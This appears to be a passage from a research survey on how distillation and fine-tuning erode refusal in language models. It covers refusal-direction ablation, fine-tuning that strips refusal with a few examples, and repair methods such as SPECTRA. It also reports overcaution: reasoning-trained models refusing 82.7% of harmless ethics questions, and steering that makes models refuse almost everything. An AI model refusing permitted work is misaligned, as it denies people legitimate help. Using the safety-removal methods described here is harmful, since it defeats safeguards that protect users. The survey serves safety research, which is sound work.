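Across families, however, the size of the internal change poorly predicts how much refusal is lost. The direction turned about as far in Qwen as in Gemma, but ASR on SORRY-Bench rose by less than 5 points for Qwen and by 35 for Gemma. On HarmBench, the chat-trained LLaMA student lost the most refusal, with ASR rising by almost 28 points, although its gap shrank by only 9%. The non-chat LLaMA student's ASR on HarmBench rose by almost 18 points with no loss of separation, though that training run may have been unusual.

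A student can therefore refuse much less often even though its internal refusal signal separates harmful from harmless prompts by as much as before. A shift in the signal common to all prompts would produce this result. The change could also have happened in layers after the one measured, or in how the model turns the signal into words.

A second problem is that the harmless prompts came from Dolly-15k, the dataset used for distillation. The students trained on it for eight passes, which may have changed how they represent those prompts in particular. Gemma's results do not even require a change in how it represents harmful ones. Its new gap is $k = 175.60/368.78 \approx 0.476$ of the old one. If the harmful average stayed where it was, the harmless average would have had to move by

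$$\sqrt{1+k^2-2k(0.53)} \approx 0.85$$

times the original gap to produce both the new gap and the cosine of 0.53. Non-chat students may have kept their original direction simply because the researchers measured activations in the chat format, in which these students had not practiced the Dolly prompts. Estimating the direction again with harmless prompts from another dataset would test this.

Ordinary instruction fine-tuning can also rotate the refusal direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the direction drifted steadily in all three models tested, with the largest change early in training. Qi and colleagues similarly found that most of the safety loss came in the first ten updates, but the matching timing does not establish that the drift causes the loss.

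### A weaker signal or stronger competition

Chhabra and colleagues compared a Llama-2-7B-Chat model fine-tuned on medical data with the original model, using 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless instructions from Alpaca. They measured the refusal signal as the separation $d'$ between the two sets of prompts. Fine-tuning reduced this separation along the original refusal direction, along the fine-tuned model's own direction, and along a new direction estimated from half the prompts and tested on the other half.

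They also measured how much layer 13 adds along the refusal direction $r$ when the model reads a harmful prompt. Each output matrix $W$ in that layer, given input $x$, contributes $r\cdot Wx$. After fine-tuning, the total had fallen by about a quarter. They applied the difference between the original and fine-tuned matrices to the same inputs, and this accounted for almost none of the drop, so most of it came from weaker inputs supplied by earlier layers. In this model, fine-tuning had weakened the signal well before the output, but most of it remained.

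Guo and colleagues, who weakened refusal in versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with just 100 Alpaca examples, found stronger competition from compliance. They used a logit lens, which converts the activations after each layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. For a harmful prompt, let $R_\ell$ be the highest score of any refusal token after layer $\ell$, and $C_\ell$ the highest score of any compliance token. Guo and colleagues tracked the margin between them:

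$$m_\ell = R_\ell - C_\ell.$$

Before the Alpaca training, the refusal scores overtook the compliance scores in the late layers. Afterwards, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and went higher, so refusal never overtook compliance. This pattern is close to the definition of suppression.

Guo and colleagues then copied activations from the safe model into the weakened one at the position of the first output token. Copying them at the final layer restored 96.9% of the original refusal margin. The researchers conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the failure, but almost no computation follows that layer, so copying its activations should restore the safe model's output wherever the damage began. Copying activations at earlier layers restored less of the margin, so the later layers of the weakened model must have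 contributed to the failure.

These accounts are compatible, since a model's refusal signal can be weaker and also have more to overcome. But both are based on fine-tuning without a teacher, and Guo and colleagues' training also damaged general knowledge. Nobody appears to have applied the logit lens to s1.1 and its starting model.

### Changing the signal

Budathoki and colleagues deleted the refusal direction from their chat-trained students and tested them on 40 harmful prompts. The attack success rate rose from 25% to 62.5% for Gemma and from 20% to 55% for Qwen, so both students were still using the direction to refuse, even though it had turned far from its original position. Deleting it should have made little difference if distillation had removed the refusal signal, which makes this result the clearest evidence that the signal was not completely removed.

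LLaMA's rate of harmful answers fell from 35% to 20% because the student gave more repetitive or off-topic answers, not because it became safer. Nine of its 40 answers were like this, compared with one before, and the judge counted them as harmless.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that deleting a refusal direction made reasoning models, including the two R1 students, more compliant. The deletion worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and typically lowered scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. Refusal seems to depend less on a single direction in reasoning models, so a change in that direction may only partly measure what distillation has done.

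Adding a direction tests whether a student can still respond to the refusal signal. When Budathoki and colleagues added the starting model's direction to their non-chat students, the attack success rate fell to 5% for LLaMA and to zero for Gemma and Qwen. But these students had mostly kept their original direction. Repeating the test on the chat-trained students, whose direction had changed, would be more informative.

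Yong and Bach's experiments with s1.1-7B are more relevant, because that student clearly started from a safety-trained model and lost most of its refusal. Subtracting the compliance direction made it refuse more often, as did adding the perceived-harm direction. Both directions came from the starting model, so the student's later computation still responds to them much as the starting model's did.

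A repair method can make a model refuse more often without restoring its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Chhabra and colleagues tested several repair methods on 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. Activation addition, which adds the refusal direction regardless of the prompt, raised the rate of false refusals by 94 percentage points on average. A model repaired this way would have a very low attack success rate because it would refuse almost everything.

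Their own method, SPECTRA, adjusts the strength of the addition to the prompt. It edits the weights so that a layer's output $h$ becomes

$$h' = h+\beta r, \qquad \beta=\alpha\, r\cdot(\Pi h),$$

where $r$ is the original model's refusal direction, $\alpha$ is a fixed strength, and $\Pi$ keeps only the part of $h$ that lies in the subspace most active on harmful prompts. A harmful prompt should therefore get a stronger push toward refusal than a harmless one.

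For a Gemma model fine-tuned on financial data, SPECTRA cut the attack success rate from 21% to zero on plain harmful requests and from 71.8% to 7.0% on harmful requests about finance, while false refusals rose by only 1.3 points. Because $\beta$ depends on the fine-tuned model's own activations, the repair could be this selective only if those activations still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. This supports the view that the refusal signal was partly suppressed rather than removed. However, most Alpaca instructions are easy to tell apart from harmful requests, so the borderline prompts in XSTest would be a harder test.

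### Recovery from a few examples

Researchers have also tried to restore refusal with a little more training. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to obey every instruction. Its share of safe answers on AdvBench fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful instructions paired with the original model's refusals, and the share returned to about 99%.

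"Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models" describes task performance as dependent on both underlying knowledge and task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. New training can disrupt task alignment while leaving the knowledge in place, and the paper calls the resulting drop in performance spurious forgetting.

Other models recovered almost as quickly. Guo and colleagues used ten safety examples to bring the attack success rate (ASR) back to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 after training on 5,000. For the R1 students, Yin and colleagues chose the 700 safety examples with the largest refusal cliffs from about 40,000. Training on these lowered the ASR on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0% for the 8B student and from 31.2% to 3.0% for the 7B.

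But fast recovery could also be new learning. Ten examples of obedience eliminated refusal in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, so ten examples can evidently change this behavior a lot in either direction. A model that recognizes harmful requests may need only a few demonstrations to learn to decline them, even if its earlier refusal mechanism is gone. A fair control would be to train a similar model that never had safety training on the same ten refusals. If the damaged model recovered refusal much faster than the control learned it, that would be evidence that some of the original mechanism had survived.

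Guo and colleagues also made weakened models begin their answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without any further training. The attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. They argue that the phrase adds no safety knowledge, so the models must have kept what they had. However, a similar opening also worked on a pretrained model in Qi and colleagues' tests, so the weakened models may simply be continuing an apology in the usual way.

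Zheng and colleagues ruled out relearning more convincingly in an experiment on factual memory. They trained a small model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 updates of this last stage, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

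The researchers then retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. When they did this after the first 150 updates, accuracy returned to nearly 100%. When they did it at the end of the last stage, accuracy returned to 96%. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have retained them. This test is less conclusive for refusal, because a few examples can teach a general rule that covers every other harmful request.

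In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain how new training can hide old facts without erasing them. They trained a small transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies whose answers came from the same pool as B's. Recall of A collapsed, then partly returned as the model learned the new facts, although A never reappeared in the training data. Recall of A then slowly declined.

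They reproduced this in a simpler model that represents each fact by a key with a shared part $\mu$ and a specific part $e_i$:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. Early in training, the errors on the new facts point in a similar direction. The internal state $h_a$ of every old fact changes at nearly the same rate, $\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\bar\delta$, where $\bar\delta$ is the average of those errors. This common shift favors the new answers but barely changes the differences between old facts. In the transformer, subtracting the shift from the model's token scores prevented the collapse and left only the slow decline, which came from changes specific to individual facts.

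Palit and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model. When they removed the largest direction from the update to each weight matrix, the model recovered most of the old facts that fine-tuning had hidden. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

Those experiments did not involve refusal, but such a shift could explain the LLaMA students. If training on harmless data moves all prompts toward compliance, a model can stop refusing the harmful ones while the gap between harmful and harmless prompts stays the same.

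Researchers could test this on s1.1-32B by subtracting the weights of its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from its own and removing the largest direction from each matrix of differences. If the edited student again refused most StrongREJECT prompts without refusing more of XSTest's harmless ones, its refusal was probably hidden by a common shift. If it still complied with the StrongREJECT prompts, the damage would have to be more specific or spread over several directions.

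## Teacher text compared with the student's own outputs

A student that imitates a teacher learns the teacher's wording, structure and response length along with its answers. If fitting this unfamiliar text is what weakens refusal, a student that learns mathematics from its own attempts at equally harmless problems should keep refusing harmful requests.

### Why imitation can move a student further

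Averaged over a student's own answers, the gradient of their log-probability is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

Training on the student's own unfiltered answers therefore produces weight updates that cancel out on average. Rewarding correct answers keeps only the updates that favor correctness, and the student already writes every rewarded answer some of the time. By contrast, SFT on teacher text raises the probability of every token in it, including phrases that the student almost never uses and that have nothing to do with solving the problem.

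Chen and colleagues describe the difference in terms of KL divergence. As noted earlier, SFT on a teacher's text minimizes the forward KL. For RLVR, the policy that maximizes the objective on a prompt is

$$q^*(y\mid x)=\frac{q_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives $f=\beta\log(q^*/q_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting that into the RLVR objective leaves

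$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{RLVR}}=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(q_\theta\,\|\,q^*).$$

Maximizing the reward therefore minimizes the reverse KL from the student to $q^*$.

SFT moves the student toward the teacher, while RLVR moves it toward $q^*$, a reweighted version of its starting model. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so $q^*$ is in effect the starting model with its wrong answers removed.

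Suppose the starting model solves a problem 30% of the time. The KL divergence of $q^*$ from the starting model is about $\log(1/0.3)\approx 1.2$, however long the answers are. If a teacher's 1,000-token solution diverges from the starting model's distribution by an average of 0.1 per token, the total is 100. These figures compare training targets, and real training may stop short of either one.

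*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) links off-policy distillation to forward KL and on-policy distillation to reverse KL. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token.

### A simulation with two peaks

Reverse KL is called mode-seeking because minimizing it can concentrate a model's probability on some peaks (modes) of a target distribution and neglect others, while minimizing forward KL spreads probability over all of them. This difference might suggest that RLVR, which corresponds to reverse KL, causes a model to forget more of its old behavior than SFT, which corresponds to forward KL.

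Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show when this expectation fails. Their target had two bell curves, an "old" one centered at −3.0 for prior knowledge and a "new" one centered at 3.5 for the task to learn. They measured learning and forgetting by how much the model overlapped each curve.

When the model was a single bell curve that began near the old peak, it had to leave that peak to reach the new one. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. The loss was smaller under forward KL, as is usually expected.

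The result changed when the model had two bell curves of its own, one near the old peak and a smaller one at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the smaller curve to the new peak and barely changed the other. Forward KL first stretched the smaller curve, then took probability from the old peak to cover the new one, and the model lost 0.12 of its old overlap. A lower learning rate prevented this drop, but the model then failed to reach the new peak.

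Training with reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when Chen and colleagues moved the new peak further from the model's second curve. On-policy training is therefore safest when the student can already do something close to the new task.

The simulation is only an analogy for refusal. It has one distribution and no prompts, whereas a language model solves the problems in some prompts and refuses others. Mathematics training can affect refusal only through shared weights, which the simulation represents with just a few numbers.

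### Teacher answers, own answers and fresh answers

Chen and colleagues then trained four Instruct models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were IFEval (following instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit), MMLU, and Countdown (combining numbers to reach a target).

The researchers trained some students on correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and some on correct answers from the student's own starting model. They trained the rest with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of RLVR that samples several answers to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. They then measured each student's gain on its training task and its average change on the other tasks. The table shows both, in percentage points, for the two largest models.

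| Training task | Llama-3.1-8B, teacher answers | Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B, teacher answers | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +25.2, −27.8 elsewhere | +18.4, −3.4 | +24.2, −5.6 | +17.0, −0.2 |
| MMLU | +11.1, −38.5 | +14.6, +0.2 | +9.4, −14.6 | +8.4, −0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5, −36.4 | +60.4, +0.5 | +10.4, −29.2 | +29.2, +0.3 |

On IFEval, Llama improved more with teacher answers than with GRPO, but its losses elsewhere were about eight times as large as with GRPO. On Countdown, both models improved more than twice as much with GRPO as with teacher answers, and GRPO caused no average loss elsewhere.

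Students also had losses when trained on their own answers, which would not be expected if the teacher's authorship were the cause. The next table shows the average loss on the other tasks for the two smallest models.

| Starting model and task | Teacher answers | Own initial answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
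| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Across the six rows, the average loss was about 21 points with teacher answers, 17 with the student's own initial answers and less than 1 with GRPO. Replacing the teacher's answers with the student's own removed only a small part of the loss, and on MMLU both students forgot more when trained on their own answers than on the teacher's. These results count against the proposal in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) to reduce forgetting by training a model on its own responses.

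The likely reason is that the student's own answers go out of date. For each prompt, the first SFT update on the starting model's correct answers pushes in the same direction as the RLVR update, differing only in scale. As the student changes, SFT keeps raising the probability of those same answers, while RLVR replaces them with new attempts.

Chen and colleagues tested this by having two Qwen students write new answers at the start of each epoch (a pass through the training prompts). These students were at least as accurate as those trained on teacher answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. The answers therefore have to stay roughly close to what the student would currently write, but they don't have to come from its latest version.

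Two other features of GRPO seem to matter less. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare answers within a group, learned less than those trained with GRPO in most cases but forgot almost as little.

These results are better evidence about forgetting in general than about refusal. The other tasks included two safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but Chen and colleagues report only averages across all the other tasks. Some of the damage also extended well beyond refusal. After learning Countdown from teacher answers, Llama-3.1-8B won 0.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, down from 41.6%.

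### How much unfamiliar text there is

Drift should also depend on how much unfamiliar text the student has to fit. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, point out that a model's divergence from its starting point has one part for the reasoning trace $z$ and another for the answer $y$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_\theta(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,q_0(z,y\mid x)\big)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_\theta(z\mid x)\,\|\,q_0(z\mid x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\theta}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_\theta(y\mid x,z)\,\|\,q_0(y\mid x,z)\big)\Big].$$

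Traces are long, so small differences at each token can add up to a large divergence even if the answers barely change.

Ren and colleagues found that training on mathematics solutions damaged safety much more when the solutions included reasoning traces. The same teacher wrote both versions, so a difference in who wrote them can't explain the result. But the traces also added thousands of tokens of the teacher's text to each example, so drift, the reasoning itself, or both could have caused the extra damage. Comparing teacher traces with equally long traces by the student would separate the two effects.

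Kini and colleagues also measured drift directly, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the reference. On harmless ethics questions, the KL divergence was 410 for s1.1-1.5B, 27 for the 1.5B R1 student and 19 for DeepScaleR, a model trained by GRPO. DeepScaleR's low figure is limited evidence for reinforcement learning, because its developers started from the R1 student rather than the Instruct model, so its divergence includes any drift from distillation. The totals also grow with response length, which may account for part of s1.1's high figure.

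A large divergence doesn't show which way a model has moved. In the same study, models trained by SFT on reasoning traces refused 82.7% of harmless ethics questions on average, compared with 0.5% for the matching Instruct models. Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence and forgetting were only moderately correlated (0.52). On MMLU, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a lower KL divergence when it learned from its own initial answers than when it learned from the teacher's (3.0 compared with 9.2), but it forgot slightly more.

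Evidence from safety training supports the narrower claim that how closely training text resembles a student's own outputs affects what the student learns and loses. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting safety examples to resemble text that the student, s1.1-7B, would produce. On two safety datasets, the student kept more of its reasoning ability with the rewritten examples than with the originals. On a third, STAR-1, it also became safer, giving harmful answers on BeaverTails 4.8% of the time instead of 17.1%.

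Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, trained two models on the original STAR-1 examples, which DeepSeek-R1 had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average safety score rose by 0.39 for the 7B R1 student but by only 0.02 for IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny. The examples were more predictable to the R1 student than to Granite, which fits the idea that students learn safety better from familiar text. But Granite also has a different architecture, and it was safer to begin with, so it had less room to improve.

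Safety can also transfer poorly through a teacher's text. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports distillation experiments in which the teacher's pretraining had included safety and the student, a model of the same size, had ordinary pretraining. Off-policy distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's text, made it less robust to attacks than on-policy distillation did. The off-policy student could even end up weaker than a version of the student with ordinary safety training. On-policy distillation lets the teacher correct the student's own partial answers, including its mistakes.

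### What the safety theorem covers

Cho and colleagues studied RLVR and refusal directly. In the theorem described earlier, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response path $r$ by $w_x(r)=e^{g_x(r)/\beta}$ and rescales, where $g_x(r)$ is the path's chance of being correct. If $s_x(r)$ is its chance of being safe, average safety under that policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s_x w_x]/\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w_x]$, and subtracting the starting model's average gives the change:

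$$\mathbb{E}_{q^*}[s_x]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s_x]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s_x,w_x)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w_x]}.$$

Independence between correctness and safety makes the covariance zero. If correct answers tend to be less safe, safety falls.

Independence is plausible for arithmetic, where nearly every path is safe. But the training prompts don't include users' harmful requests. The theorem treats each prompt separately, and neither the reward nor the penalty covers these requests. A policy that refuses them and one that answers them can therefore both be optimal, and which one training produces depends on the shared weights.

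Cho and colleagues also show that when independence fails, the change in safety cannot exceed the square root of the $\chi^2$ divergence, another measure of distance between the new policy and the old. This worst-case limit is loose at the settings they used, with $\beta$ at 0.001 or less. If each path is either always right or always wrong, and the starting model is right with probability $a$, the limit is close to $\sqrt{1/a-1}$. That is about 33 percentage points at 90% accuracy. At 50% accuracy or below, it is about 100 points or more, which places no restriction on the change.

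### What happened to refusal under RLVR

The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem. Cho and colleagues compared six models trained by RLVR with their starting models and found that the rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). For the two SFT students, OpenThinker and s1.1, the rate rose by about 25 points. They conclude that RLVR maintains safety.

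The average conceals a split between starting models. The table combines Cho and colleagues' five prompt sets, weighting each by its number of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% → 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% → 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% → 44.1% |
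| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% → 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% → 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% → 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR (GRPO), mathematics | 59.8% → 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR (REINFORCE++), mathematics | 59.8% → 39.4% |

The overall improvement comes entirely from the two runs that began with the already unsafe Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the other four runs, harmful answers became slightly more common. The three models that started from a safety-trained checkpoint got worse by 0.7, 2.4 and 4.0 points. The smaller changes could be due to chance, but the rise for the 32B model is more than three standard errors.

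RLVR therefore weakened refusal somewhat, but much less than SFT did. The closest comparison is among the three 32B students, which all began as the same model. The increases for the two SFT students were about four and nine times as large as the RLVR student's. The test format probably did not hide a larger loss from RLVR. Cho and colleagues tested every model with the plain prompt they used in their own RLVR training, and other researchers have found that refusal usually weakens most in the training format.

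A bigger problem is that RLVR hardly improved the 32B model, so it changed too little to have much opportunity to damage the model. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, it rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, which is one more problem solved. OpenThinker reached 93.2% and 60.0% on the same tests, and s1.1 reached 91.6% and 53.3%.

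The run that started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B partly addresses this objection. Its MATH500 score rose by 13.6 points, more than OpenThinker's 11.6, but its rate of harmful answers rose by only 2.6 points, compared with OpenThinker's 15.2. However, this model had never been through safety training, so it had less refusal behavior to lose.

### Reward-trained models that were unsafe

Yong and Bach seem to have found counterexamples. Two of their nine reasoning models, Nemotron and UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, were trained with reinforcement learning, according to their documentation, and both had an attack success rate of at least 60%. If either had started from a safety-trained model, this would be strong evidence that rewarding a model on harmless problems can destroy its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

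Nemotron's developers started from the 1.5B R1 student, which apparently came from a model without safety training. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) notes that some of the R1 students came from models without instruction tuning. Nemotron was probably unsafe before its reinforcement learning began, and a method that preserves a model's existing level of safety would have left it unsafe.

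UniReason is harder to interpret because Yong and Bach give its starting model only as "Qwen3", which could mean the pretrained checkpoint or the released chat model. UniReason would contradict the small losses in Cho and colleagues' experiments if it started from the chat model, but the pretrained checkpoint may never have refused reliably. Testing the exact starting checkpoint on StrongREJECT would settle the question.

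### Are harmless prompts enough?

The comparison at 32B separates the effect of the prompts from the effect of the text the student learns to write. The RLVR student was trained on harmless problems, saw no refusals and was rewarded for doing what the user asked. If those conditions were enough to cause a large loss of refusal, it should have become about as unsafe as OpenThinker or s1.1. Its small loss suggests that these conditions cause some of the damage, but not most of it.

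This conclusion would be firmer if the students had learned the same amount. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with SFT and with GRPO, using the same pool of problems and the same number of updates, and SFT produced better reasoning. They do not report safety scores for this comparison, and they caution that such results depend on the data, the training budget and the reward. A fair safety test would require training both kinds of student to the same mathematics score and then measuring refusal. The s1K questions would be unsuitable because they were selected from problems that two Qwen models could not solve, so a Qwen student would rarely earn a reward under GRPO.

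RLVR and SFT on teacher traces differ in who writes the text, how often it is renewed, and probably how much long deliberation it contains, so comparing them does not show that the teacher's authorship weakens safety behavior. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, renewing the text mattered more than changing its author, while Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the deliberation matters. A student trained on harmless prompts can lose much or very little of its refusal behavior, depending on what it learns to write in response.

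## Whether refusal is forgotten faster than other skills

Imitating a teacher can damage many skills that the training data don't exercise, so a student that refuses less may be losing refusal along with other skills. Some researchers think refusal is unusually fragile. Qi and colleagues, for example, attribute its weakness to safety training that concentrates on the first few tokens of a response. Others think refusal is forgotten like any other skill. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) treats the loss of safety after mathematics training and the loss of mathematical accuracy after training on code as the same problem, with the same remedy.

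If refusal weakens much more than comparable skills in the same student, the cause is probably something particular to refusal, such as its position at the start of an answer or its conflict with compliance. If other skills weaken just as much, general drift may be enough to explain the loss.

### Choosing a scale

A fair comparison has to measure several skills in the same student, because different training runs do different amounts of damage. It also needs a common scale, and the choice of scale can change which skill appears to be forgotten faster. Suppose a student's refusal rate falls from 95% to 75% while its accuracy on another test falls from 50% to 35%. Refusal has lost more points (20 against 15) but a smaller share of its starting value (21% against 30%). Failures to refuse have become five times as common, while wrong answers have become only 1.3 times as common.

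Sabbaghi and colleagues' theory gives one reason to prefer log-odds. They consider every fine-tuned model $q$ whose average KL divergence from the starting model $q_0$ is at most $\rho$, and look for the one that earns the lowest reward $r(x,y)$. The solution is

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{q_0(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim q_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[e^{-r(x,y')/\lambda}\big]},$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ means a larger shift. If $r$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the log-odds of success fall by $1/\lambda$ on every prompt, whether the model started at 60% or 95%. Equal pressure on two skills should therefore produce equal falls in log-odds.

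For small shifts, the lowest average reward that fine-tuning can reach is about

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.02$, a behavior that succeeds 95% of the time can lose about 4 percentage points, and one that succeeds 77% of the time can lose about 8. A behavior close to its ceiling should lose fewer points under the same pressure. However, this reasoning applies to a single prompt. A benchmark score averages over prompts of varying difficulty, so its log-odds are only a rough guide.

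Skills also have different floors, meaning the scores a model would get without having learned them. A model can only forget the part of its score above the floor. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, offers up to ten answers per question, so a model that has forgotten everything still scores about 10% by guessing. Refusal also has a floor. In Cho and colleagues' tests, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to only 26% of prompts.

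### Refusal and instruction following in distilled students

Besides refusal rates, Zhao and colleagues measured the students' scores on MMLU-Pro, the instruction-following test IFEval, and LiveBench, a set of general tasks from which they left out mathematics, coding and reasoning. The table shows each student's change in percentage points from its starting model, with the share of the starting score lost in parentheses.

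| Student | MMLU-Pro | LiveBench | IFEval | Refusals on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | −15.4 (28%) | −15.5 (43%) | −33.6 (50%) | −57.9 (61%) |
| OpenThinker-32B | −8.9 (13%) | −8.4 (16%) | −23.1 (30%) | −49.0 (52%) |
| s1.1-32B | −23.3 (35%) | −19.4 (36%) | −39.9 (52%) | −45.6 (48%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | +1.0 (none) | −6.2 (10%) | −12.9 (14%) | −6.5 (7%) |

In both OpenThinker students, refusal fell more than the other skills. In s1.1-32B, refusal lost more points, but instruction following lost a slightly larger share of its starting score. Zhao and colleagues put that student's loss on IFEval, which measures instruction following, at 47.38% in their introduction, but the scores they report fell from 77.26 to 37.34, or about 52%. R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost twice as many points on instruction following as on refusal.

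On the log-odds scale, refusal fell by 3.5 and instruction following by 1.4 in OpenThinker-7B, by 3.1 and 1.1 in OpenThinker-32B, and by 3.0 and 1.7 in s1.1-32B. Refusal therefore fell between 1.7 and 2.9 times as much as instruction following in these three Qwen students, but in the 70B Llama student both fell by 1.0. Refusal seems easier to lose than most skills, but instruction following is nearly as easy to lose, and no rule holds for all four students.

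General knowledge held up better than either, as we would expect if the training data still exercise it. The mathematics and science questions in s1.1 require some factual knowledge, but they rarely ask for an answer with a word limit or a required closing phrase.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the instruction-following losses to reasoning that focuses on a request's content and neglects its formal requirements. In one example, a user asked for a response ending with an exact phrase. R1-Distill-Llama-70B outlined five suitable steps but failed because it added the word "the" to its last sentence. The same student improved on LiveBench's data analysis tasks, from 51.8 to 57.0, while its instruction following fell from 85.4 to 71.9 and its language comprehension from 43.8 to 33.1. Zhao and colleagues attribute the data analysis gain to the large amount of code-formatted text in the student's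 training data, which resembles the tables in those tasks.

Changing how a student reasons helps with the loss of both instruction following and safety. When Zhao and colleagues replaced s1.1-32B's reasoning trace with a short summary of it, the student's IFEval score rose by 59.74%, which would recover a little over half of the loss. Skipping the trace made all the reasoning models they tested safer. Some of the damage to both behaviors therefore comes from how the student uses its trace, but this does not explain why refusal fell further in the OpenThinker students.

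### Refusal among many other behaviors

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) compared many more behaviors within each training run. They trained seven instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data. The supervised runs used 60,000 examples, half from the domain and half general. Other runs used direct preference optimization (DPO) on 126,000 preference examples. This was ordinary domain training rather than reasoning distillation, but the supervised runs used the same loss as distillation on teacher text.

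Thede and colleagues tested the models on tasks drawn from 28 benchmarks before and after training, and reported each change as a percentage of the starting score. The table shows the average change for each family after supervised training on the legal data.

| Behavior | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of bullets, tables and emoji | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
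| Attempting incomplete tasks | −17.5% | −54.9% | little change |
| Consistency over several turns | −16.6% | −10.2% | small loss |
| Covering the main points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | −4.3% | −11.3% | little change |

Accuracy in other languages also dropped by up to 29.4% in the Llama models but barely changed in the Gemma models. The model families differed so much that a ranking of skills by fragility in one would not hold for another. Thede and colleagues suspect the cause is differences in the original training data.

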